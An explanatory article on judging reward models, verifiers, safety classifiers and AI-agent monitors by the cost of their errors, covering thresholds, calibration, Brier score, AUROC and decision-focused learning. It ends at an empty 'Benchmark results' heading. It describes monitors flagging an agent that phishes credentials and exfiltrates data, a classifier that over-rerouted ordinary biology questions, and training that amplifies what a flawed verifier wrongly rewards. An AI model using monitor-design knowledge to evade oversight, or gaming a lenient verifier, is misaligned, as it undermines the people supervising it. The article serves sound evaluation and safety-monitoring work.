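# Judging Reward Models and Monitors by the Cost of Their Errors

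## From a score to a decision to a cost

Reward models, verifiers, safety classifiers and monitors are programs that score what an AI system produces. A filter uses the score to block messages that rate too high for danger, a chatbot uses it to choose which of several answers to show, and a training run uses it to adjust a model so that its answers score better. Researchers mostly rank these programs by accuracy, which counts every error alike, although the consequences are seldom alike. A filter that stops a student's question about vaccines wastes a few minutes, while one that lets through a serious request for help with a pathogen may contribute to a disaster. Should people rank these programs by accuracy, or by the loss their errors cause in the decisions based on their scores?

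Researchers habitually measure accuracy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for programs that sort cases into two classes at two of the three, the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks for reward models also focus mostly on accuracy.

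### Four kinds of scorer

A reward model scores an AI system's answers as a substitute for human judgement. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the preferred answer gets the higher score. Given two drafts of a condolence letter, a good reward model scores the more fitting one higher. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the system that produces the answers or actions being scored is called the policy.

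A verifier marks an answer right or wrong, and the mark serves as the reward in training. It may compare the last line of a maths solution with an answer key, or run code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives an example of how even simple cases go wrong: a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

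A safety classifier labels a single prompt or response as harmful or harmless, usually so that another part of the system can block or reroute it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that reroutes flagged biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. At launch it rerouted almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because a single misuse could be catastrophic. Some weeks later it retrained the classifier, which cut the rerouting by about 85%.

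A monitor watches the run of an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as email or a web browser, and raises an alarm when the run looks unsafe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a run in which the agent drafts a phishing email, collects the passwords that come back, logs in and, dozens of messages later, mails the stolen data to the attacker. The paper's monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10 as the run goes on and raise an alarm once the rating reaches a set level. An alarm can lead to automated safeguards or human review, both mentioned in the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of checking, from probes on a model's internal activity up to human responders.

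In all four cases a score feeds a rule, the rule triggers an action, and the action has a consequence. The cost of an error depends on the whole chain. For monitors, Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that operators deploy a score together with a way of aggregating it and a threshold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a first filter that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends the ones it flags to a stronger classifier. In a one-stage system, a wrong flag could mean a refusal for an innocent user. In this two-stage system, a wrong flag at the first stage leads to some extra computation, so the system can tolerate many more of them at that stage. The system as a whole refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use.

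### Three rules for using a score

With safety classifiers and monitors, the system usually acts on a case if its score reaches a fixed threshold. Reward models are often used for best-of-n selection, in which the system samples n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In training, the policy produces answers, the reward model or verifier scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

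The same error can be harmless under one of these rules and harmful under another. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a certain prompt 0.2 too high. Picking the highest-scoring answer still gives the same result, because the order of the answers doesn't change. Training may be unaffected too, because GRPO, a common training algorithm that Gupta and Joshi describe, subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, which cancels the extra 0.2. But if an operator releases only answers that score at least 0.7, an answer that deserves 0.55 will be released.

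An error on a rare kind of answer behaves differently. Suppose that a reward model gives the top score to any answer with a certain confident opening, that these answers are bad, and that they make up one in a thousand of the policy's answers. With a threshold, one answer in a thousand is wrongly accepted. With best-of-16, a bad answer is chosen whenever at least one of the sixteen samples has the opening, which happens on about 1.6% of prompts. In training, the rate may not stay low, because each such answer earns a high reward and the policy then writes more of them. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

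A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still do badly under the third rule. Razin and colleagues proved that training can be extremely slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. Best-of-n would not have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

### Names for errors and their costs

For safety classifiers and monitors, a false alarm is a harmless case that the system flags, and a miss is a harmful case that it doesn't flag. For verifiers, a false acceptance is a wrong answer that earns the reward, and a false rejection is a right answer that doesn't.

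Most papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but these terms are easy to confuse because "positive" means harmful in the literature on monitors and correct in the literature on verifiers. Pramod and colleagues call a flag on a harmless run a false positive, which means the monitor was too strict. Gupta and Joshi use the same term for a wrong answer that earned a reward, which means the verifier was too lenient. Reducing false positives therefore means making a monitor more lenient but a verifier stricter.

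| Scorer | Error from being too strict | Error from being too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier or monitor | False alarm ("false positive") | Miss ("false negative") |
| Verifier | False rejection ("false negative") | False acceptance ("false positive") |

Aggregate accuracy is the share of cases that a scorer gets right, with every error counted alike. For a reward model, each case is a pair of answers, and the model gets it right by scoring the better answer higher. The cost ratio is how many times worse one kind of error is than the other. Besides money, costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness, both of which Elkan (2001) mentions. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan's paper, also observes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

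Regret is how much worse the chosen decision is than the best one available, measured in the units of the goal, such as dollars, patients or solved problems. Decision-weighted loss is any measure that weights an error by its effect on the decision, such as expected cost or regret. Accuracy is a special case because, as Flores and colleagues explain, ranking by accuracy amounts to ranking by regret with both kinds of error weighted equally.

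### A worked example

Suppose an assistant holds 100,000 conversations and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, is 0.1%.

Monitor A never raises an alarm. It is right about the 99,900 harmless conversations and wrong about the 100 harmful ones, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Monitor B catches 80 of the harmful conversations and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It makes 1,019 errors (20 misses and 999 false alarms), so its accuracy is 98.98%. Only 80 of its 1,079 alarms, or 7.4%, are correct. Monitor A has the higher accuracy, even though using it is no better than having no monitor.

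Classifiers like A do occur in practice. Elkan described how C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, often cut a tree back to a single node when all classes but one were rare. The resulting tree put every case in the common class, so it was useless when missing a rare case had serious consequences.

If a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 1, monitor A's 100 misses cost 100,000. Monitor B's 20 misses and 999 false alarms cost 20 × 1,000 + 999 = 20,999, about a fifth as much. A perfect monitor would cost 0, so these totals are also the two monitors' regrets.

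The result depends on the assumed costs. Going from A to B removes 80 misses and adds 999 false alarms, so B is better only if a miss is more than 999/80, or about 12.5, times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm locks an innocent customer out of an account and a miss lets through a rude joke, the ratio may well be below that, and then A, the more accurate of the two, is the right choice. If the cost of an alarm is a reviewer's time, the 80 additional correct alarms also have to be counted, since Elkan insists on measuring all costs from the same baseline. Counting all 1,079 additional alarms raises the break-even ratio from about 12.5 to about 13.5.

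The low share of correct alarms comes from the base rate. B is right about 99 of every 100 harmless conversations, but there are 999 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Write b for the base rate, h for the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches and f for the share of harmless cases that it flags. Then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

and B costs less than A when the cost ratio exceeds f(1 − b)/(hb). The next table keeps monitor B exactly as it is (h = 80%, f = 1%) and changes only the base rate.

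| Base rate | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Share of B's alarms that are right | Cost ratio above which B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.98% | 7.4% | 12.5 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 98.81% | 44.7% | 1.24 |
| 10% | 90.0% | 97.1% | 89.9% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 89.5% | 98.8% | 0.01 |

Test sets tend to resemble the bottom row, while real traffic is closer to the top rows. In the benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built, half of the runs in one main set and about two thirds in the other are harmful. They note that misuse is rare outside such benchmarks, so they report the share of harmful runs caught at a fixed false alarm rate, a measure that does not depend on the base rate. Axelsson (1999) had already raised this concern in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance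 of systems that look for break-ins on computer networks.

The effect is large in current systems. *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish safety classifier, cites an earlier test on real user traffic in which perhaps a few percent of inputs were harmful. Only 11.4% of the flags from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small open classifier, were correct, against 77.7% for the Polish-language Bielik Guard. On test sets rich in harmful text, broad classifiers that flag a great deal score well, so systems rank differently on the two kinds of test. Differing definitions of harm complicate such comparisons. Qwen3Guard also covers topics such as elections and privacy that the Polish scheme leaves out, so a flag can be correct under Qwen3Guard's policy but wrong under the Polish one.

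*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to look for hidden manipulation in model outputs. The share of flags that were correct likewise fell in every category as the manipulation became rarer, and it collapsed at a base rate of 5%. *SITO* (2026), which evaluates a commercial moderation service, addresses this problem by recalculating the share for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The recalculation takes only arithmetic, but it relies on the catch rate and the false alarm rate holding up on real traffic.

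Accuracy can also be misleading when comparing two versions of the same classifier. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested safety classifiers with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless cases, one classifier caught 40.0% of the harmful cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it. An operator who cannot tolerate a higher rate of false alarms should prefer the version without reasoning, even though its overall accuracy is lower.

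### Evaluating by cost and training on cost

Whether to evaluate by cost and whether to train on cost are separate questions, though discussions often confuse them. Even if the costs are known and monitor B is the better choice, it does not follow that its developers should have trained it with each miss weighted a thousandfold. Elkan cared a great deal about costs but still recommended ordinary training for the standard methods of the time, with probabilities estimated from the data as they are and costs used only afterwards, when deciding what to do about each case. Flores and colleagues also distinguish the measure used to judge a classifier from the loss used to train it. So if training on cost fails in an experiment, that is evidence against the training method, but it does not settle whether cost was the right measure for comparing the results.

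This confusion is easy to make with reward models because there are two rounds of training. Developers first train the reward model on human comparisons, then train a policy to raise its score. If someone trains a policy with each of two reward models and prefers the one that produces the better policy, they are evaluating the reward models by their consequences, even though both may have been trained with an ordinary loss that doesn't include the cost of errors.

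## Error costs, thresholds and the usual classification metrics

Elkan recommended training a classifier in the ordinary way and bringing in error costs only afterwards. The costs then affect only the threshold. If the classifier gives each case a probability of being harmful, the best threshold follows from the two error costs by a few lines of algebra. Conversely, anyone who ranks classifiers by accuracy, or by AUROC (the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case scores above a randomly drawn harmless one), is implicitly using some set of costs, which can be worked out.

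### The best threshold

Suppose a classifier gives a conversation probability p of being harmful. A false alarm costs C_FA, a miss costs C_M, and correct decisions cost nothing. The rule in Elkan is to take the action with the lower expected cost. Flagging the conversation is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_FA. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pC_M. Flagging is at least as good when (1 − p)C_FA ≤ pC_M, which rearranges to

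$$p \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, so the operator should flag every conversation with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the conversations flagged close to the threshold will be harmless, and this is correct because avoiding one miss justifies 1,000 false alarms.

With equal costs, the threshold is 1/2. The machine learning library scikit-learn also uses 1/2 by default, but its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is most likely not optimal for a given task.

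Counting the reviewing time for correct alarms barely changes the threshold here. If every alarm costs 1 in reviewing time, right or wrong, and an uncaught harmful conversation costs 1,000, the threshold moves from 1/1,001 to 1/1,000. More generally, the threshold depends only on how much worse one action is than the other for each kind of case. Elkan criticised the cost table for a well-known German data set on bank loans, in which refusing a loan costs 1 if the customer would have repaid and 0 if not. The bank's cash flow is the same either way, so the two entries should be equal. The faulty table still gives the right threshold (refuse if the chance of default is above 1 in 6), but it gives wrong totals when comparing groups with different shares of good customers.

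Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%. Similarly, a safety classifier could use a much lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for rude jokes.

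### Calibration

The formula gives the right threshold only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases with a score of 10% are harmful, and likewise for every other score. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk now hears that his risk is 4% and may turn down a biopsy he needs.

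Calibration isn't sufficient either. A classifier that gives every conversation the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two conversations apart.

Many scores, such as a monitor's suspicion rating from 1 to 10, are not probabilities. An operator can use labelled cases to convert these scores into probabilities, or try different thresholds on those cases and keep the one with the lowest cost. Elkan recommended trying thresholds for naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose probabilities are usually too extreme but which tends to rank cases correctly. Flores and colleagues cite theoretical work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues showing that the two methods are equivalent.

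A classifier that is calibrated on a test set can also be miscalibrated on real traffic. Elkan proved a formula for correcting probabilities when only the base rate changes. The formula multiplies the odds of harm by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. For example, a classifier calibrated on data that is half harmful might give a conversation a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, the base-rate odds fall from 1:1 to 1:999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

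If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag at a corrected probability of 1/1,001, which corresponds to almost exactly 50% on the original scale. The default threshold happens to be right in this case because the excess of harmful examples in the data offsets the high cost of a miss. If a miss were only 10 times as bad, a 50% threshold would be far too low.

Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 conversations with scores near 0.1%, about ten should be harmful if the scores are calibrated, but chance could make the count five or fifteen.

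### Regret at a given cost ratio

To compare whole classifiers, Flores and colleagues write c for the false alarm's share of the two costs, C_FA/(C_FA + C_M). This is the same number as the best threshold. It is 1/2 when the costs are equal and 1/1,001 when a miss is 1,000 times as bad. As before, b is the base rate, h the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless cases that it flags. The regret per case is then

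$$R(c) = c\,(1-b)\,f + (1-c)\,b\,(1-h)$$

The first term is the cost of false alarms, and the second is the cost of misses. In the earlier example (b = 0.1%), with c = 1/1,001, R is about 0.001 for monitor A, which never raises an alarm, and about 0.00021 for monitor B (h = 80%, f = 1%).

At equal costs both kinds of error have weight 1/2, so R is half the error rate and

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2R(1/2)$$

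Flores and colleagues use prostate cancer to show how odd it can be to assume that false positives and false negatives have equal costs. They assume that treatment does the same harm to everyone who gets it, and that untreated cancer does a larger harm. The cost of an unnecessary treatment is then the full harm of treatment. The cost of a missed cancer is the harm of the cancer minus the harm of treatment, which the patient is spared. These costs are equal only if treatment is half as bad as the disease. Someone who judges a screening test by accuracy therefore assumes that erectile dysfunction, a side effect of treatment, is half as bad as death.

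### Two tests that swap places

The choice of c matters only if it changes which classifier is best, and it easily can. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two tests for a condition that 20% of patients have. One catches 95% of the sick and wrongly flags 50% of the healthy. The other catches 50% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. Both have an AUROC of 0.725. The table gives the errors per 1,000 patients and the total cost at four cost ratios, with a false alarm costing 1, for each test and for treating everyone or no one.

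| | Misses | False alarms | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 4:1 | Cost at 19:1 | Cost at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 10 | 400 | 410 | 440 | 590 | 1,400 |
| Specific test | 100 | 40 | 140 | 440 | 1,940 | 10,040 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Treat no one | 200 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 3,800 | 20,000 |

The specific test has an accuracy of 86%, against 59% for the sensitive one, and is better when a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. The sensitive test is better when a miss is 4 to 40 times as bad. Above 40, treating everyone is better than using either test to decide on treatment. AUROC is the same for both tests, so it does not show when to use one, the other or neither.

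It seems uncommon for one classifier to beat its rivals at every cost ratio, so the choice of ratio can change which one ranks first. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison of classifiers by Provost and colleagues on ten data sets, only one of which had a classifier that dominated all the others. Hand adds that developers mostly compare a classifier with slightly modified versions of itself, and that the ranking of such similar classifiers is especially likely to change with the cost ratio.

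### Metrics that average over cost ratios

When nobody knows the exact cost ratio, one solution is to average the regret over many ratios. The Brier score, which Brier introduced in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is an average of this kind. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

To see the connection, take a harmful conversation with a score of 0.3. Imagine one operator for every value of c between 0 and 1, each using the best threshold, which is c itself. All the operators with c above 0.3 miss the conversation, and each of them loses 1 − c. Together they lose

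$$\int_{0.3}^{1}(1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-0.3)^2}{2} = 0.245$$

which is half the squared error. If a harmless conversation has score s, the operators with c below s raise a false alarm and lose c each, which adds up to s²/2, again half the squared error. So the Brier score is twice the average regret, with all values of c weighted evenly. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state this theorem, though their proof contains it. It has no effect on rankings.)

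Weighting all values of c equally is a strong assumption. Half the weight goes to cases in which a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 0.1% goes to cases in which a miss is at least 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

Log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true outcome. It is also an average of regret, but each value of c has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so extreme cost ratios count for more. Ratios between 100 and 1,000 have the same total weight as those between 1 and 10. Suppose one classifier scores a harmful conversation at 1% and another scores it at 0.01%. An operator with a cost ratio of 1,000 would catch the conversation with the first classifier and miss it with the second. The squared errors are almost the same (0.980 and 1.000), but the log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Log loss is more informative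 than squared error when misses are rare and very costly.

AUROC doesn't seem to involve costs at all, but Hand showed that it is also an average of regret. For a calibrated model,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } R(s) \text{ over the model's own scores } s}{2b(1-b)}$$

Here the weights come from the model. If most of its scores are near 2%, AUROC mostly reflects regret at c = 2%, where a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If a rival model gives more spread-out scores to the same cases, its AUROC reflects other cost ratios. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers to decide who is taller. In one of the paper's artificial examples, two classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.75, but equal costs get about 70% of the weight for one and none for the other. How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm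 depends on the problem, so it should not change with the classifier.

Hand's remedy, the H-measure, averages regret with the same weights for every classifier. By default the weights are proportional to c(1 − c), so they are highest at equal costs and fall to zero at the extremes. Hand then rescales the result so that a perfect classifier gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. On a small dataset of bank customers, the H-measure and AUROC ranked two classifiers in opposite orders. The first had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H-measure of 0.038, and the second had an AUROC of 0.591 and an H-measure of 0.035. Both classifiers were barely better than chance, and the differences are tiny. The example shows that the two measures can disagree, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

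Hand admits that the default weights are arbitrary and recommends that researchers who know something about the costs use their own weights as well. The software by Anagnostopoulos and Hand allows this and has a newer default for data in which one class is rare. The original default is a poor choice for catastrophic misses because it gives only about three millionths of its weight to cost ratios above 1,000. The Brier score gives these ratios over 300 times as much weight.

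Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, object that Hand's argument assumes operators always choose the best threshold, which they consider far too optimistic. They instead assume that an operator picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, regardless of the costs. If all values of c are equally likely, the expected loss then falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the weights on c are the same for every classifier. This answers the charge of incoherence but gives little reason to use AUROC, because an operator who knows anything about the costs will not set the threshold at random, and even a perfect ranking can lead to a substantial loss under these assumptions.

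### Net benefit and scores with bounds

Medical statisticians developed their own way of including costs. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, wanted a method that takes clinical consequences into account but needs no data beyond those used to test the model. The method is based on net benefit, which for n patients is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{c}{1-c}$$

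where true positives are sick patients that the test flags and false positives are healthy ones. The factor c/(1 − c) is an exchange rate between the two. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and each unnecessary biopsy cancels a ninth of a cancer found.

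At a cost ratio of 1,000, monitor B's 999 false alarms cancel about one of its 80 catches, which leaves a net benefit of 79 catches per 100,000 conversations. This may be easier to explain to a manager than a regret of 0.00021, but Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals b − R(c)/(1 − c), so both measures rank classifiers identically at any single threshold.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and Elkin used decision curves to compare models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, finding which model was best and the range of thresholds at which a model was useful. In the biopsy example of Vickers and colleagues, using a model is better than biopsying every man except at thresholds below 2 or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is as good as avoiding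 about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any serious cancer.

Assel and colleagues used net benefit to argue against the Brier score. Their example compares two tests for a disease that is fatal if missed but fairly harmless to treat, such as cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors should prefer the more sensitive test, and at a threshold of 5% (a cost ratio of 19) its net benefit is higher, at 0.169 against 0.098. But its Brier score is far worse, at 0.41 against 0.14 (lower is better). Part of this gap comes from reading each result as a probability of 0 or 1. When Assel and colleagues instead used the actual share of sick patients after each result, the scores were 0.139 and 0.117, so the sensitive test still scored worse, but by much less. Treating no one also has a better Brier score than treating everyone.

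The averaging explains these results. Over all values of c, the average regret is 0.205 for the sensitive test and 0.070 for the specific test. Much of the difference comes from values of c that no doctor would accept for a fatal disease with a mild treatment. If c is between 5% and 20%, corresponding to cost ratios between 19 and 4, the sensitive test is better, with an average regret of 0.059 compared with 0.093 for the specific test.

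Flores and colleagues draw the same lesson and propose to keep the Brier score but average only over a plausible range. If c lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, the average regret is

$$\frac{1}{2(u-l)}\;\text{mean}\left[(y-\bar{s})^2-(y-\bar{y})^2\right]$$

where y is the outcome, s is the score, and a bar means that any value outside the range moves to the nearest bound. Moving the scores in this way loses nothing that matters. If every plausible threshold is at least 5%, scores of 1% and 4% lead to the same decision. When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparison by Assel and colleagues with bounds of 5% and 20%, the resulting order was almost the same as the order by net benefit at 5%. The one exception was treating everyone, which does well at a threshold of 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

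They also tried the method on real data about breast cancer risk. Doctors disagree about how high the risk should be before a woman takes the preventive drug tamoxifen, and the suggested thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. One of four models, adjusted during training for a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the lowest average regret within the disputed range, about 18% below that of the other three. This is a single data set, but choosing a model by its ordinary Brier score here would mean rejecting the most useful one.

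The bounded score still depends on how one averages within the range. Suppose a team believes that a miss is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Weighting all values of c in this range equally puts over 90% of the weight on cost ratios below 1,000. The bounded version of log loss, which Flores and colleagues also derive, splits the weight evenly between ratios below and above 1,000. The log loss version seems more sensible when the uncertainty covers several powers of ten.

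Neither version removes the need for calibrated probabilities, and scores from different populations are not comparable. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) recommends comparing models only on the same data and reporting a baseline that always predicts the base rate. With a base rate of 0.1%, this baseline has a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks excellent even though the baseline is useless. Flores and colleagues suggest reporting how much of the baseline's regret a model removes. With a base rate of 20%, the baseline scores 0.16, so a model that scores 0.10 removes 37.5% of the baseline's regret.

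### When accuracy or AUROC is the right choice

The conference survey by Flores and colleagues also shows that researchers rarely use any of these alternatives to accuracy and AUROC. The table gives the shares that the language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, recorded among papers with two-class classifiers.

| Conference | Papers reporting accuracy | Papers reporting AUROC or a related measure |
|---|---|---|
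| ICML (machine learning) | 55.8% | Second most common after accuracy |
| FAccT (fairness) | 61.3% | Second most common after accuracy |
| CHIL (health) | 33.6% | 78.8% |

The Brier score and log loss appeared as evaluation measures in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% of those at ICML. The researchers confirmed the main pattern with a stronger model and checked a handful of papers by hand. They found the records for accuracy and AUROC reliable, but those for precision and recall sometimes required judgement.

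Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers often choose metrics that don't fit how people will use the classifier. The counts support the claim that accuracy and AUROC dominate, but the mismatch is harder to establish. The stronger model also classified nearly all the papers as concerning decisions made separately for each case, with no quota, but Flores and colleagues left this result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

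Whether there is a quota makes a large difference. Suppose reviewers can read exactly K conversations a day, and P of that day's conversations are harmful. If T of the K conversations they read are harmful, there are K − T false alarms and P − T misses. The total cost is

$$c(K-T)+(1-c)(P-T) = cK+(1-c)P-T$$

Only T depends on the classifier. If one monitor finds 30 harmful conversations among the 200 that the reviewers can read and another finds 25, the first is better at every cost ratio. The share of reviewed conversations that are harmful and the share of all harmful conversations that reviewers find both give the same ranking as T. This assumes that the quota is worth filling. If reading the last 50 conversations costs more than it brings, the reviewers should stop earlier, and the comparison between monitors again depends on the costs.

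Flores and colleagues base the choice of metric on whether there is a quota and whether the threshold or quota is known when someone selects the classifier.

| | Separate decision for each case | Fixed quota of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit, or accuracy if the costs are equal | Share of the top K cases that are harmful |
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score or log loss, preferably with bounds | AUROC |

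Accuracy is the right choice when both errors are about equally bad and the test data have the same base rate as real use. AUROC is reasonable when the review quota could be almost anything, or when a developer only wants to know how well a model ranks cases and will calibrate it later. But AUROC covers every quota from none of the traffic to all of it, and a team that can review one conversation in a thousand uses only a small part of that range. This is a serious problem for agent monitors.

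Developers may need two of these metrics for a single classifier. If it blocks messages automatically, each decision is separate, and the developers need at least a rough range for the costs of its errors. If it also sends its highest-scoring cases to a fixed number of reviewers, the developers can judge that use by counting the harmful cases the reviewers find.

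## Training a predictor on the cost of its decisions

Most of the decisions discussed so far concern one case at a time, such as whether to flag a conversation, but others depend on many predictions at once. A delivery company may predict the travel time on every road and then choose a route with an optimiser, a program that finds the best option. Some errors matter more than others here too, because a bad prediction for a road that no sensible route includes does no harm.

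Decision-focused learning trains a predictor to minimize the regret of the final decision instead of the size of the prediction errors. It uses regret during training, not just to compare finished predictors, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

### Regret through an optimiser

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, survey the field. Let c be the true costs, such as the travel times on all the roads, and let ĉ be the predicted costs. The optimiser picks w*(ĉ), the decision that would be cheapest if the predictions were right. When the cost of a decision is a sum, as it is for a route, the regret is

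$$\text{Regret}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

The first term is the true cost of the chosen decision, and the second is the true cost of the best one.

Suppose there are two routes, which take 10 and 12 minutes. The table compares two predictors.

| Predicted times | Mean squared error | Chosen route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 22 | 100 | First | 0 |
| 11.5 and 11 | 1.6 | Second | 2 minutes |

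The second predictor's squared error is about 60 times smaller, but a driver who relies on it takes the slower route. The first predictor overestimates both routes by 10 minutes, so the faster route still looks faster. Similarly, a reward model that scores every answer to a prompt 0.2 too high still ranks the same answer first. Regret only measures how well the predictions serve one particular decision, and the first predictor would be a poor choice for telling a customer when the parcel will arrive.

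A more accurate predictor can also lead to worse decisions on average over many cases, not just for a single pair of predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which one route always costs 1 and the cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather, that ranges from 0 to 8. The best choice changes at about x = 1. A least-squares fit matches the data much better than a rival fit, but it puts the change at x = 4, so the driver takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. The rival fit puts the change in the right place. Much of the data lies where the right choice is obvious, and least squares fits those points more closely by fitting the few near x = 1 less well.

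### Why regret is hard to train on

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. They compute how the loss would change if each prediction moved slightly, then adjust the model in the direction that lowers the loss. When the loss is regret, the gradient is usually zero, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the model. In the two-route example, regret is 2 whenever the first predicted time is above the second and 0 whenever it is below. Changing a prediction from 11.5 to 11.4 leaves regret the same. Where the two predictions are equal, regret jumps and has no gradient.

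Mandi and colleagues explain in their survey that linear optimisation problems in general behave like this, because the best decision is always one of a finite number of corner solutions. Liu adds that multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number leaves regret unchanged, so regret does not determine their scale either.

Elmachtoub and Grigas got round the problem with a surrogate, a better-behaved loss that replaces the real one during training. Theirs is called SPO+, after "smart predict-then-optimize". Rearranging the formula in Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, gives

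$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}} = \tilde c^\top w^*(c) - \tilde c^\top w^*(\tilde c), \qquad \tilde c = c + 2(\hat c - c)$$

Here c̃ is the true cost plus twice the prediction error. The SPO+ loss is the cost of the truly best decision under c̃, minus the lowest cost of any decision under c̃. If two routes take 10 and 12 minutes and the predictions are 11.5 and 11, the errors are 1.5 and −1, so c̃ is 13 for the first route and 10 for the second. The first route is truly the best, but under c̃ it is 3 minutes slower than the second, so the loss is 3.

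In this example, SPO+ depends only on the predicted gap, which is the second predicted time minus the first. The loss is 3 at a gap of −0.5, 2 at a gap of 0, 1 at a gap of 0.5, and 0 at any gap of 1 or more. Regret jumps at a gap of 0, whereas SPO+ falls steadily until the gap reaches 1, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. SPO+ is never lower than regret, so a low SPO+ guarantees a low regret. It also penalises predictions that favour the right route by less than half the true gap, which leaves a margin of safety.

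Training on SPO+ can make a prediction less accurate. If the two predictions are 20 and 20.5, it raises the second one further from its true value of 12, because that widens the gap between them.

Another drawback is computing time, since the optimiser must run for every training example on every pass through the data. In a test by Mandi, Berden and colleagues on scheduling tasks around electricity prices, training took 36 seconds with squared error and 1,103 seconds with SPO+. Storing and reusing earlier solutions cut the time for SPO+ to 98 seconds.

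### Benchmark results

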